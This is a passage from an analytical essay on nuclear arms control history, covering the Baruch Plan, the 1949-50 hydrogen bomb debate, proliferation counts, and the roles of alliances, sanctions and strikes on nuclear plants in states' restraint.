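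Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require states to destroy existing ones. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, states would discuss verification only once the treaty was in force. The two sides therefore disagreed about who should take a risk first. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the United States still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

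Both governments refused to take that risk. With American forces leaving Europe and Soviet troops still there, the United States would not give up its atomic deterrent without controls. The Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto. Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, condemned the American plan as a way to preserve a monopoly. In private, a Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control. On 30 December 1946, the UN commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss reported that day. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan.

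The Soviet position was not completely fixed. In November 1946 Stalin agreed that Molotov could propose permanent international inspection. A former adviser to the French delegation wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that a Soviet proposal of 1947 closely resembled the later Non-Proliferation Treaty. But Holloway, discussing Stalin and Molotov's correspondence in *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center), warns that these moves do not show that either man thought an agreement possible or desirable. Stalin also wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its nuclear monopoly, and a reasonable-sounding counter-proposal helped him do so.

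Franck and colleagues wrote that only a lack of trust, not a lack of desire, could prevent an agreement. On this view, neither side wanted the bomb for its own sake, and enough reassurance would have let both abstain. Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. If Gromyko was right, the two leaders were in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, and escaping it would have required the kind of monitoring that Stalin's secretive state was least willing to accept.

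The American monopoly on atomic bombs was less useful than the phrase "decisive advantage" suggests. It lasted four years, but in that time the United States could not make Stalin accept its plan or stop his programme.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fuse and release energy. Deuterium is cheap, and adding more of it makes a larger explosion, so the only limit on the bomb's power is what a ship or aircraft can carry. American scientists had studied the idea since 1942. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, a few physicists and politicians campaigned for a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super".

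The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to start a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The eight members present reported on 30 October 1949, and none of them supported a crash programme, although they gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

Six members, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to develop it. They thought a weapon with no limit on its power might become a weapon of genocide, and that owning it would turn world opinion against the United States. They hoped American restraint would set an example. They argued that if the Soviet Union built the weapon anyway, America could retaliate about as effectively with its many atomic bombs.

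The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light". But they proposed that the United States hold back and invite other countries to pledge to do the same. They thought other countries could probably detect a violation even without inspectors, because developing the weapon would require a detectable test.

The committee still supported atomic weapons and recommended producing more bomb material and new atomic weapons for the battlefield. In effect, it argued that the United States already had a substitute for the Super in its atomic bombs. The committee expected a Super to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb but to destroy only 20 to 100 times the area, since the area destroyed increases roughly with the two-thirds power of the energy. The United States had about 170 atomic bombs at the end of 1949, so the substitute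 was still limited, but four years later it had more than 1,000.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Truman that it would be "intolerable" for only the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb, and that American restraint would not stop others from building it. On 31 January 1950 Truman met Acheson, Lilienthal and the Secretary of Defense for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, they nodded, and he said there was no choice. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, describes these events in a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books.

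Truman asked about suspicion, but his advisers disagreed mainly about exposure. Suppose owning a Super does more harm than good, so that *a* is −2. If atomic bombs deter a Soviet Super as well as an American Super would, *l* equals *c*, and the United States should abstain even if it is certain that the Soviet Union will build one. If *l* exceeds *c* by 6, as in the earlier example, the United States should build a Super if suspicion exceeds 25 per cent. The answer to Truman's question could therefore settle the matter only for someone who already believed that atomic bombs were a weaker deterrent than a Super.

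### Would Stalin have held back too?

| Date | Country | Test | Yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike, the first large fusion explosion | 10 |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | "Layer cake", a bomb with a limited fusion stage | 0.4 |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo, a design that aircraft could carry | 15 |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | First full Soviet hydrogen bomb | A few |

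A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT. The yield for August 1953 comes from Nuclear Weapon Archive.

The Soviet programme did not begin as a reply to Truman. German Goncharov, a Soviet weapons designer who used archives closed to foreign scholars, dates its official start to 10 June 1948 in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*. On that day, almost twenty months before Truman's decision, the government ordered research into a hydrogen bomb and set up a new team of theorists. (It also ordered a separate room for one of them, the young Andrei Sakharov.)

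In March 1948 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union documents that described the American design in detail. Soviet leaders took them as direct evidence that the United States might be making great progress. In fact the American work had a low priority, and the design was unworkable. The Soviet Union thus began its official programme because it overestimated a rival, as the United States had done with Germany.

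Truman's decision then made the Soviet effort more urgent. Goncharov (1996) reports in *Thermonuclear Milestones* that the committee in charge of the Soviet programme met within four days to discuss how to advance the hydrogen bomb, and that a new government order followed on 26 February. Holloway concludes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that American actions affected the direction and pace of Soviet work. American restraint might therefore have slowed the Soviet Union, but there is no sign that it would have made Stalin stop.

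Sakharov thought American restraint would not have halted the race. He wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen an American refusal as either a trick or stupidity, and would have tried to take advantage of it either way. EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov* quotes the passage. A reviewer of Holloway's book in The Independent also rejects the idea that restraint could have worked, because Soviet research had its own momentum. The committee's majority was almost certainly wrong to hope that Stalin would follow an American example.

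### Would restraint have been dangerous?

If restraint was safe, the United States could have tried it even with little hope that Stalin would do the same. The physicist Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, made this case in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). He assumed that the United States would have chosen not to develop the hydrogen bomb in 1950, that the Soviet Union would have gone ahead anyway, and that the Soviet test of August 1953 would have prompted an American crash programme.

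In the worst plausible case, the Soviet Union would still have tested a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. York estimated that the United States would have tested one between September 1955 and April 1956, helped by better computers and several more years of theory. The United States would have been at most about five months behind, and turning a prototype into a large arsenal usually takes years. Meanwhile, it would have had its stock of atomic bombs and a 500-kiloton fission bomb, which was more powerful than the Soviet device of 1953.

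York thought it more likely that without the example of Mike, the Soviet Union would not have tested a full hydrogen bomb until 1957 or 1958, after the Americans. One of his reasons was that he suspected Soviet scientists had learned about the design from Mike's fallout, but Goncharov's evidence indicates that they learned nothing of interest from the test. They kept working on the design they had got from Fuchs until early 1954, when they found the idea behind a practical bomb. York's other reason, that Mike proved there was a better design to look for, may still be right.

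His worst case doesn't depend on either reason, and the later evidence makes it more believable. The Americans found their key idea around March 1951 and tested it twenty months later. The Soviet Union also needed somewhat less than two years. If either side had started late, it could probably have caught up before the other had many weapons. Lewis Strauss, the Atomic Energy Commission member who first called for the crash programme, claimed the United States would not have had time to catch up. Bundy called this "almost surely nonsense".

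The hydrogen bomb therefore probably did not give a decisive advantage over a rival that already had many atomic bombs, but American leaders built it because they believed it might. Bundy still thought Truman had chosen correctly, given how the choice was put to him, because no president could have survived politically if he had held back and the Soviet Union had then appeared to pull ahead.

### The test ban that nobody proposed

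Bundy complained that Truman's advisers offered him only two choices, to race or to abstain alone. They could have offered a ban on testing hydrogen bombs, based on the suggestion from Fermi and Rabi. Nobody could be sure that a hydrogen bomb worked without testing it, and other countries could detect a large test from outside the tester's borders. A test ban would therefore have had much the same effect as a ban on the weapon, without inspectors on Soviet territory. Both sides could have continued theoretical work, so neither would have been helpless if the other cheated.

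This answers the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, since monitoring from abroad reveals little that would help an attacker. It was also practical in at least one respect, because from 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had a treaty against atmospheric nuclear tests, which they enforced without inspectors. But that treaty only limited how they tested weapons they already had, while the earlier ban would have denied them a new weapon.

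The ban would have had weaknesses. The American system for detecting distant tests was new and had only just become ready in time for the Soviet test of August 1949. The two sides would also have needed to agree on which weapons the ban covered, and each would have wanted a definition that permitted its own projects. The committee itself supported tests of "boosted" atomic bombs, which use a little fusion to make fission more efficient. The Soviet "layer cake" contained more fusion fuel than a boosted bomb but was less powerful than the largest American fission bomb.

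Stalin might also have refused. Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have accepted a ban or that it would have lasted, but he thought it significant that nobody tried. One reason nobody did was secrecy. George Kennan, the State Department's chief planner, did not know how many atomic bombs his country had, and the committee's scientists were forbidden to argue their case in public. Oppenheimer warned Kennan that any plan less strict than Baruch's would cause too much dispute inside the government to affect the decision in time. The failure of Baruch's plan in 1946 had made officials wary of any agreement without full inspection, even one designed to work without it.

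Only one other person seems to have pressed the idea seriously. In early 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the war, urged Acheson to seek an agreement before the first test, because afterwards it would be too late. Acheson would not try to stop a project with so much support, and nobody took the proposal to Truman. Neither government ever raised an alternative with the other, so the hydrogen bomb is weak evidence about whether such an agreement could have held. It is much better evidence of how hard it was for officials to propose one while they feared falling behind.

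## How many states that could build nuclear weapons did so?

Ten states have built nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. Barnett and colleagues say that many countries built them, and take this as evidence that humanity could not control the technology. The ten are about one in twenty of the world's states, but most states never had the means to build a bomb, so a fair test has to compare the ten with all the states that could have built one.

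### States that tried

Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, traced what states decided about the bomb from the late 1930s onwards. He found that 31 had at least explored the possibility of a weapons programme, 17 had launched one, and ten had acquired weapons they could deliver to a target. Ten out of 31 is 32 per cent, so most states that considered the bomb never got it. But ten out of 17 is 59 per cent, so most states that launched a programme succeeded. (Another summary of Bleek's paper gives 16 programmes, which would make the success rate slightly higher.)

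The relevant percentage depends on when a state's interest counts as serious, and scholars define that point differently. In their rival list, Jo and Gartzke count building an enrichment plant or buying a reactor as nuclear activity, but leave out small reactors for basic research. *The Oracles of Proliferation* (Pelopidas 2011) cites an upper estimate of 39 states that engaged in nuclear activities at some time, whether or not they had decided to pursue a bomb.

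Counting the states that acquired nuclear weapons is not straightforward either. Wellerstein's *Proliferation, Nuclear* lists eight states that tested weapons between 1945 and 2006. Israel and South Africa bring the total to ten, although Israel has never acknowledged its weapons. India tested what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive in 1974, but did not declare itself a nuclear-armed state until 1998. Three more states inherited Soviet weapons without having built any.

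| What the state did | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
| Explored or launched a programme but never acquired weapons | 21 | Egypt, Libya, Sweden, Switzerland and others |
| Built weapons and kept them | 9 | United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea |
| Built weapons and dismantled them | 1 | South Africa |
| Inherited weapons and gave them up | 3 | Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine |

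By Bleek's totals, 14 of the 21 states in the first row never launched a programme and seven did.

### States that could have

The hardest step in building a nuclear bomb is producing the highly enriched uranium or plutonium it needs. A state that can do this but has not built a weapon has nuclear latency, which scholars often measure by looking for plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium from used reactor fuel.

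Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, searched for such plants in the 69 countries that had built a research reactor. They found 241 plants in 31 countries between 1939 and 2012. Ten of the 31 went on to acquire nuclear weapons, which is again 32 per cent. (That Bleek's list also has 31 states is a coincidence. His states had considered a bomb, whereas these could make material for one.)

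This definition of ability is generous because one small plant is enough. The 31 states include Algeria and Romania, and also Yugoslavia, which could make only small amounts of plutonium in a laboratory. A later book by Fuhrmann separates states that could make only grams of material from those that could make enough for at least one bomb. Thirteen states stopped at the first stage, ten stopped at the second, and ten built weapons. By this stricter standard, 20 states could have built a bomb and half of them did.

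Under other definitions of capability, a much smaller share of the capable states built nuclear weapons. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count 32 states that have had an enrichment or reprocessing capability. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, said in 2004 that 40 countries could make nuclear weapons.

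| Who counts as able to build a bomb | Number of states | Share that built one |
|---|---|---|
| States that could make enough material for a bomb | 20 | 50% |
| States with any enrichment or reprocessing plant (Fuhrmann and Tkach) | 31 | 32% |
| States with either capability (Whitlark and Mehta) | 32 | 31% |
| ElBaradei's estimate | 40 | 25% |
| States that had built a research reactor | 69 | 14% |

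The looser counts can easily mislead. Sagan, an American political scientist, criticises Greenpeace for claiming in 2005 that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons within several months. Fuhrmann and Tkach point out that Jo and Gartzke's index of general scientific and industrial resources gave Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela the highest possible score for 2001, although none of them could make bomb material. The best estimate is therefore that between a third and a half of the states that could build nuclear weapons did so.

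This count makes ability look more likely to lead to weapons than it is, so it does not show that a state has at least a one-in-three chance of building a bomb once it becomes able to. It includes the United States and the Soviet Union, which built their first plants in order to make bombs and so had made the decision before they had the ability. It also leaves out some rich industrial countries that could have built a plant but never wanted one.

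Some of the states that abstained, however, gave up less than it seems. Japan has no nuclear weapons, but it could assemble an arsenal fairly quickly in a crisis. Fuhrmann and Tkach found preliminary evidence that states with the capacity to build nuclear weapons are less likely to become targets in military disputes. A state may therefore get some of a bomb's protection without building one, and keep the option of building one later.

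### What forecasters expected

Few experts in the 1960s thought that so many states would abstain. In March 1963 President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. In 1975 the number was six, or seven with India. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, collected decades of such forecasts and found that most were far too pessimistic. (Yusuf takes Kennedy to have meant new nuclear states, but he was speaking of the total.)

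| Forecaster | What the forecast listed | States listed | Built weapons by now |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Planning Association, 1960 | States that could make bombs within five years | 12 | 3 |
| Beaton and Maddox, 1962 | States that could build a bomb by 1971 | 10 | 3 |
| Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense, 1963 | Possible new nuclear powers within ten years | 8 | 4 |
| Beaton, 1966 | Possible new nuclear powers between 1975 and 1985 | 8 | 2 |
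| CIA, 1975 | States with the potential and incentives to develop nuclear explosives | 10 | 2 |

The 1960 and 1962 lists are especially useful because they reflect what people knew at the time about which states could build nuclear weapons. Between a quarter and a third of the states on them did so, roughly the share Fuhrmann and Tkach found in retrospect. The other lists were predictions of which states would want the bomb, but only McNamara's was more accurate. Of his eight states, China and Israel had weapons within ten years, and India and South Africa got them later. Australia, Germany, Japan and Sweden never did.

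Yusuf's main explanation is that early forecasters focused too much on technology and too little on what governments wanted. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that "no country has resisted the temptation" to build atomic weapons once it could. This was probably false even then, since Beaton and Maddox thought Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957.

Although forecasters overestimated how many governments were determined to build a bomb, they underestimated how fast a determined government could do it. Five days before the Soviet test of August 1949, American intelligence repeated its estimate that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953. In 1963 it thought China would not have enriched uranium ready for a bomb before 1966, but China used enriched uranium in its first test in 1964.

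The warnings may also have helped prevent what they predicted. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests when he gave his figure, and the treaty against atmospheric tests followed that summer. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and states that had them promised to work towards disarmament. A forecast that leads governments to act can turn out wrong even if it was reasonable at the time.

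### The renunciations that experts overlooked

Pelopidas thinks the experts' errors came partly from the word "proliferation". The strategist Albert Wohlstetter applied it to nuclear weapons in 1961, taking it from biology, where it describes cells that multiply by dividing. The word suggests that weapons breed more weapons without anyone deciding to build them. Pelopidas argues that experts who think this way remember each new nuclear state and forget the states that stopped. They may disagree about how fast the weapons spread and whether this is dangerous or stabilising, but they all assume it will continue.

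Experts were also slow to believe that a state had no nuclear weapons. After South Africa announced that it had dismantled its arsenal, intelligence agencies remained suspicious long after inspections had ended. When American forces found no nuclear weapons in Iraq in 2003, some experts suggested that Iraq had buried its weapons or moved them to Syria.

Egypt is Pelopidas's main case against the idea of a chain reaction, in which one state's bomb leads its neighbours to build their own. Egypt started a military nuclear programme in the 1950s, when few people knew of Israel's programme and Egypt had the stronger conventional forces. By the early 1970s, Israel's programme was better known, Egypt had lost the 1967 war, and it had no reliable Soviet promise of protection, yet it gave up its programme.

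Pelopidas counts 28 states that gave up nuclear ambitions and ten that built a bomb. The 28 include states that only briefly considered building one as well as states that worked on one for years. In Bleek's figures, ten of the 17 states that launched a programme acquired weapons. States were therefore less likely to give up once they had launched a programme.

Pelopidas's claim that success in acquiring nuclear weapons has become rarer is more convincing. Ten states acquired them in the 61 years from 1945 to 2006, and none has in the almost twenty years since. At the earlier average rate, about three more states would have done so by now, and the chance of there being none was about 4 per cent. This rough calculation counts against the idea of a steady spread.

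### States that gave up their weapons

South Africa built six bombs and had a usable weapon for about ten years. It dismantled its arsenal in 1990 and 1991, as the Cold War was ending, and President F. W. de Klerk announced this in March 1993. Nelson Mandela's government, which took office the next year, did not reverse the decision. South Africa is the only state that has given up nuclear weapons it built, so its example shows that disarming is possible but doesn't show that many states would do it.

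When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine and Kazakhstan had the world's third- and fourth-largest nuclear arsenals on their territory. In May 1992 they and Belarus agreed to return the weapons to Russia, and by 1996 they had done so. Pelopidas counts all three as former nuclear states, and by his count the number of nuclear-armed states fell from ten in 1991 to six in 1996, or from eleven to seven if India is included.

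This makes the fall look larger than it was, because Moscow still controlled the launch codes for the long-range missiles. The three states gave up valuable material and a chance to gain control of the weapons, but not an arsenal they could readily have used. Russia promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders and seized Crimea in 2014, and a government that inherited nuclear weapons today would have that example in mind.

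### Could people forget how to build a bomb?

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented". Many people think this is impossible because people would still know how to build the weapons even if every state dismantled them. MacKenzie and Spinardi used interviews with weapons designers, among other evidence, to argue that much of the necessary skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and from experienced colleagues and cannot fully write it down. If states stopped designing weapons for long enough, the last people with this skill would die, and a later programme would have to reinvent much of what they knew.

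The first nuclear programme took about three years. The next four all took longer, which suggests that written knowledge was not enough to build a bomb. The Soviet Union had detailed information from Klaus Fuchs and still needed four years after Stalin ordered a crash programme. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but Britain needed almost six years from its decision in January 1947 to its first test. France took about five years and China almost nine, counting from Jo and Gartzke's starting dates. Lack of skill explains only part of the delay, because these programmes also had less money than the American one and spent much of the time producing fissile material.

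The United States has since lost some of this skill. When it refurbished one type of warhead in the 2000s, it struggled to make a material called Fogbank because it had kept few records of the process and most of the people who knew how to make it had left. Engineers eventually learned to make it again. Simple bombs may need less tacit skill than modern warheads. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design in under three years.

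Forgetting how to build nuclear weapons would therefore delay a new bomb more than prevent it, but the delay could make a ban easier to enforce. If inspectors have a 5 per cent chance each month of discovering a secret programme, they have a 14 per cent chance of finding one that takes three months and an 84 per cent chance if it takes three years. But the skill would take decades to disappear. Until then, former nuclear powers could rebuild fairly quickly, and each would know that the others could too.

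### The weapons that remain

No nuclear-armed state is letting its weapons-building skills disappear. All nine continued to modernise their arsenals in 2025, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. They had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, down from a peak of roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s.

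That reduction is one of the largest in the history of arms control, but it may be about to end. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that 9,745 of the warheads were in military stockpiles for potential use, about 130 more than a year earlier, though part of the apparent rise reflects new information about Russia's arsenal. The world total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads, and they are doing so more slowly than before. China's arsenal grew from about 600 to 620 warheads during 2025. Even if it exceeds 1,000 by 2030, SIPRI expects it to be only about a quarter the size of the current American or Russian stockpile.

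The treaties are also weakening. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and the two countries have not replaced it. Kristensen and Korda note that its end stopped the official declarations that had let outsiders check their estimates. In May, for the third review conference in a row, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document. The treaty is still in force, but SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, called the outcome another blow to the bargain between states with nuclear weapons and states without them.

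The determinist claim can be true even if many states abstain, because it requires only one to build the bomb. If each of the 31 states with an enrichment or reprocessing plant had a 90 per cent chance of abstaining, independently of the others, the chance that all 31 would abstain was only about 4 per cent. But several states built the bomb partly because a rival already had it, so if the first builders had held back, others would have had less reason to start.

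The states that abstained are strong evidence that neither the ability to build a nuclear weapon nor its military value forces a government to build one. But the world has had nuclear weapons since 1945, and no major power that built them has given them up. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council have them, and nearly half of the world's people live in the nine nuclear-armed states. Germany and Japan, which have two of the largest economies among the states that abstained, have both relied on American nuclear protection.

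## What kept other states from building nuclear weapons?

Between a third and a half of the states that could build nuclear weapons did so. If the others held back for reasons that could apply to every state at once, it looks more plausible that all states could forgo such a weapon. But their restraint depended on another state having the bomb if they held back because a nuclear-armed state protected or threatened them.

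Scholars have proposed five main explanations. In the game with two rivals, each explanation changes what a state gains as the only builder (*a*), what it loses if only its rival builds (*l*), what it loses if both build (*c*), or how likely it thinks its rival is to build (*p*).

| Explanation | Main change in the game |
|---|---|
| The state sees little need for a bomb | Lower *l*, and often lower *a* |
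| An ally protects it | Lower *l* |
| Other states threaten sanctions | Lower *a* and higher *c* |
| Other states threaten to attack its nuclear plants | Lower *a* and higher *c* |
| A treaty reassures it about its rivals | Lower *p* |

### States that saw little need

Most states have never tried to build a nuclear bomb, and many could say they have no threats that call for one. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) quotes Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984, as saying, "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." Yet his navy was secretly working on uranium enrichment at the time, so a lack of threats doesn't always keep a state from developing technology it could use to build a bomb.

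In 1996 Sagan sorted the possible motives into three models. In the security model, a state builds the bomb to deter a rival that it can't deter any other way. In the domestic politics model, scientists, officers or politicians promote the bomb because it brings them budgets or votes. In the norms model, governments build or refuse the bomb because of what they think a modern, respectable state does. Sagan warned that scholars often start from a decision to build and work backwards to a threat they assume caused it, which makes the security model look better than it is.

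Jacques Hymans put more weight on individual leaders. *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) analysed speeches by leaders of France, Australia, Argentina and India. Hymans argued that leaders decide to build a bomb when they see a particular foreign country as a natural enemy and their own nation as at least its equal. Fear makes them exaggerate the danger (*l*), and pride makes them exaggerate what a bomb would do for them (*a*). Few leaders feel both, which would explain why few states build bombs. Argentina had an advanced nuclear industry and a rival in Brazil, but on Hymans's account its leaders never wanted a bomb. The main difficulty is that leaders who talk about an enemy often have one, and four countries are too few to separate the effect of a leader's outlook from that of the real danger.

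Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* (2007) compares nine states in East Asia and the Middle East and argues that leaders who stake their political survival on exports and foreign investment avoid the bomb because it frightens investors and invites sanctions. Leaders who rely on the army and protected industries have less to lose. The argument fits Japan in the first group, and North Korea and Saddam Hussein's Iraq in the second. It fits South Korea and Taiwan less well, since both were growing rich from exports in the 1970s while they worked towards a bomb. Both stopped, but they also depended on the United States for their defence, so economic policy may not have been the reason.

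### Protection by an ally

A security guarantee is an ally's promise to defend a state, in some cases with nuclear weapons. A state with a guarantee has less to lose by facing a nuclear-armed rival without a bomb of its own. Earlier research had cast doubt on whether guarantees discourage states from seeking nuclear weapons, so Bleek and Lorber (2013) tested this in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, using a statistical comparison of many states and a study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They concluded that guarantees significantly reduce a state's tendency to seek nuclear weapons.

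The United States has often protected states in dangerous places, which are also the most likely to want a bomb, so the true effect of its guarantees could be larger than the estimate. But an ally that offers protection can also threaten to withdraw it, and a statistical link between guarantees and abstention doesn't show whether states abstained because they felt protected or because they feared losing that protection.

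In 1971 the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from South Korea, about 20,000 soldiers, over the objections of President Park Chung-hee. Park started a secret weapons programme and arranged to buy a plant from France that could separate plutonium. When American officials found out, they warned him that the whole relationship was at risk, including military protection, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in early 1976. Doubts about American protection had encouraged the programme, but the United States could also put pressure on South Korea by threatening to withdraw that protection.

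West Germany promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, as part of the agreement that let it rearm and join NATO. Its leaders still sought a share in nuclear weapons, and in 1957 and 1958 they discussed developing them jointly with France and Italy. Gene Gerzhoy argued in 2015 that West Germany gave up these ambitions because the United States threatened to stop protecting it, and that protection alone would not have been enough.

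Taiwan is the clearest case of pressure. It began working towards a bomb after China's first test in 1964, and the United States forced it to stop the most suspicious work in the late 1970s. The American defence treaty with Taiwan ended in 1980, but the nuclear programme continued quietly. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese scientist who had been informing the CIA left for the United States, and the Americans then made Taiwan shut down its main research reactor. Taiwan gave up its programme after its formal protection had weakened. *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (Ladha, 2017) argues that security guarantees have been remarkably useful overall, but counts Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as allies that went some way towards a bomb despite having such a guarantee.

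Protection and pressure together can keep a state from building the bomb when neither would alone. Suppose a state's rival already has the bomb, so *p* is 1 and the state should build if *l* exceeds *c*. With *l* = 10 and *c* = 4, it builds. If an ally's promise cuts *l* to 5, it still builds, because 5 is more than 4. But if building would also end the alliance, and that loss raises *c* from 4 to 7, the state does better not to build.

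France was also an American ally, and it built a bomb. Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris. The United States could hardly punish France by leaving it undefended, because France lies behind West Germany, which American troops were going to defend anyway. In a survey experiment in Britain, even credible American guarantees made respondents more willing to invest in Britain's own nuclear forces, because they feared being drawn into a war that the United States had started.

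### Sanctions

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, finds that American sanctions have deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes since the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible and the United States began to use them regularly. Miller also finds that they have been ineffective at stopping programmes already under way, and these failures have given sanctions a poor reputation.

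The successes of sanctions are easy to miss because of a selection effect. The governments with the most to lose from sanctions give up the idea of a bomb before any are imposed, and those that go ahead are the ones best able to withstand them. Suppose twenty governments are considering a bomb, and the threat of sanctions persuades twelve not to start. The other eight start, and sanctions later stop one. A study of the sanctions that were imposed would show one success in eight, although the policy had stopped thirteen of the twenty governments.

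States that never started a weapons programme rarely leave records explaining why, so it is hard to know how many the threat deterred. Fewer states started programmes after the late 1970s, but by then most states had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and some of the most determined governments had already begun. Miller argues persuasively that the threat contributed to the decline, but we can't tell from the decline how much it contributed.

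The same reasoning helps to explain a finding in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) that states with nuclear energy programmes are no more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons. Such programmes attract monitoring that can uncover weapons work. They also make sanctions more painful, because a state with reactors often depends on foreign fuel and equipment.

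Sanctions work only if the state that threatens them is willing both to impose and to lift them. During the 1980s the United States kept sending aid to Pakistan despite its nuclear programme, because it wanted Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Keeping sanctions on a state that has complied also undermines them, because they give a government no reason to hold back if it expects them whether or not it builds a bomb. In 2018 President Trump left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and restored American sanctions, although IAEA inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its limits. Miller (2019) recommended making relief prompt and meaningful after a bargain, and sometimes putting nuclear restraint ahead of other disputes.

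Unlike an equal rival, an outside power with a much larger economy can keep punishing a state for building the bomb even after the state's rival has one too. Its sanctions can therefore raise *c* as well as lower *a*, and the threat of them can restrain even a state that is sure its rival will build.

### Attacks on nuclear plants

States have also tried to stop programmes by force. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear sites or materials in states without nuclear weapons. The first were Allied raids on a plant in occupied Norway, meant to deny Germany heavy water for its reactor research. The table lists the most important later attacks.

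| Date | Attacker | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Israel | Osiraq reactor, Iraq | Reactor destroyed |
| 1991 | United States | Many Iraqi nuclear sites | Some badly damaged, others missed because nobody knew of them |
| 2007 | Israel | Al Kibar reactor, Syria | Reactor heavily damaged, and Syria bulldozed the remains |
| June 2025 | Israel and the United States | Iranian enrichment plants and other sites | Known plants destroyed or badly damaged |
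| From February 2026 | United States and Israel | Iran, including nuclear sites | Further damage and a wider war |

Governments considered many more attacks than they carried out. India planned to bomb a Pakistani enrichment plant and called off the raid at the last minute. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant. President Kennedy considered striking China's nuclear programme, and the Clinton administration considered striking North Korea's in 1994. Fear of the military consequences helped to dissuade both administrations.

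*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear sites or seriously considered it. A past violent conflict between the two made either more likely. According to Fuhrmann, all the attacked states that lacked nuclear weapons were undemocratic. Fuhrmann and Kreps say that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not generally deter attackers who felt seriously threatened. Another team reran their analysis in 2020 and got the same result for violent conflict, although this confirms only the calculation. The data combine attacks with plans, and historians are more likely to know about an attack than about a plan a government dropped.

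Nuclear weapons should appeal most to weak states with dangerous enemies, but few such states have them. Debs and Monteiro think the threat of attack explains why. On their theory, a state builds a bomb only if it has both the willingness and the opportunity. It is willing if it faces a serious threat that no reliable ally deals with. It has the opportunity if its enemies would lose too much by attacking before the bomb is finished.

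Suppose a finished bomb is worth 50 to a state and the programme costs 10. If an enemy attacks before the bomb is finished, the state gets no bomb and loses another 40. Starting the programme is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is below about 44 per cent. A militarily powerful state can keep that chance low because attacking it would mean a major war. An ally can also keep it low, but the ally's protection may leave the state with less reason to want a bomb. Debs and Monteiro conclude that protected states don't want the bomb and that weak, unprotected states can't get it. The most dangerous case is a state whose ally's support is strong enough to discourage an attack but too weak to make the state feel safe.

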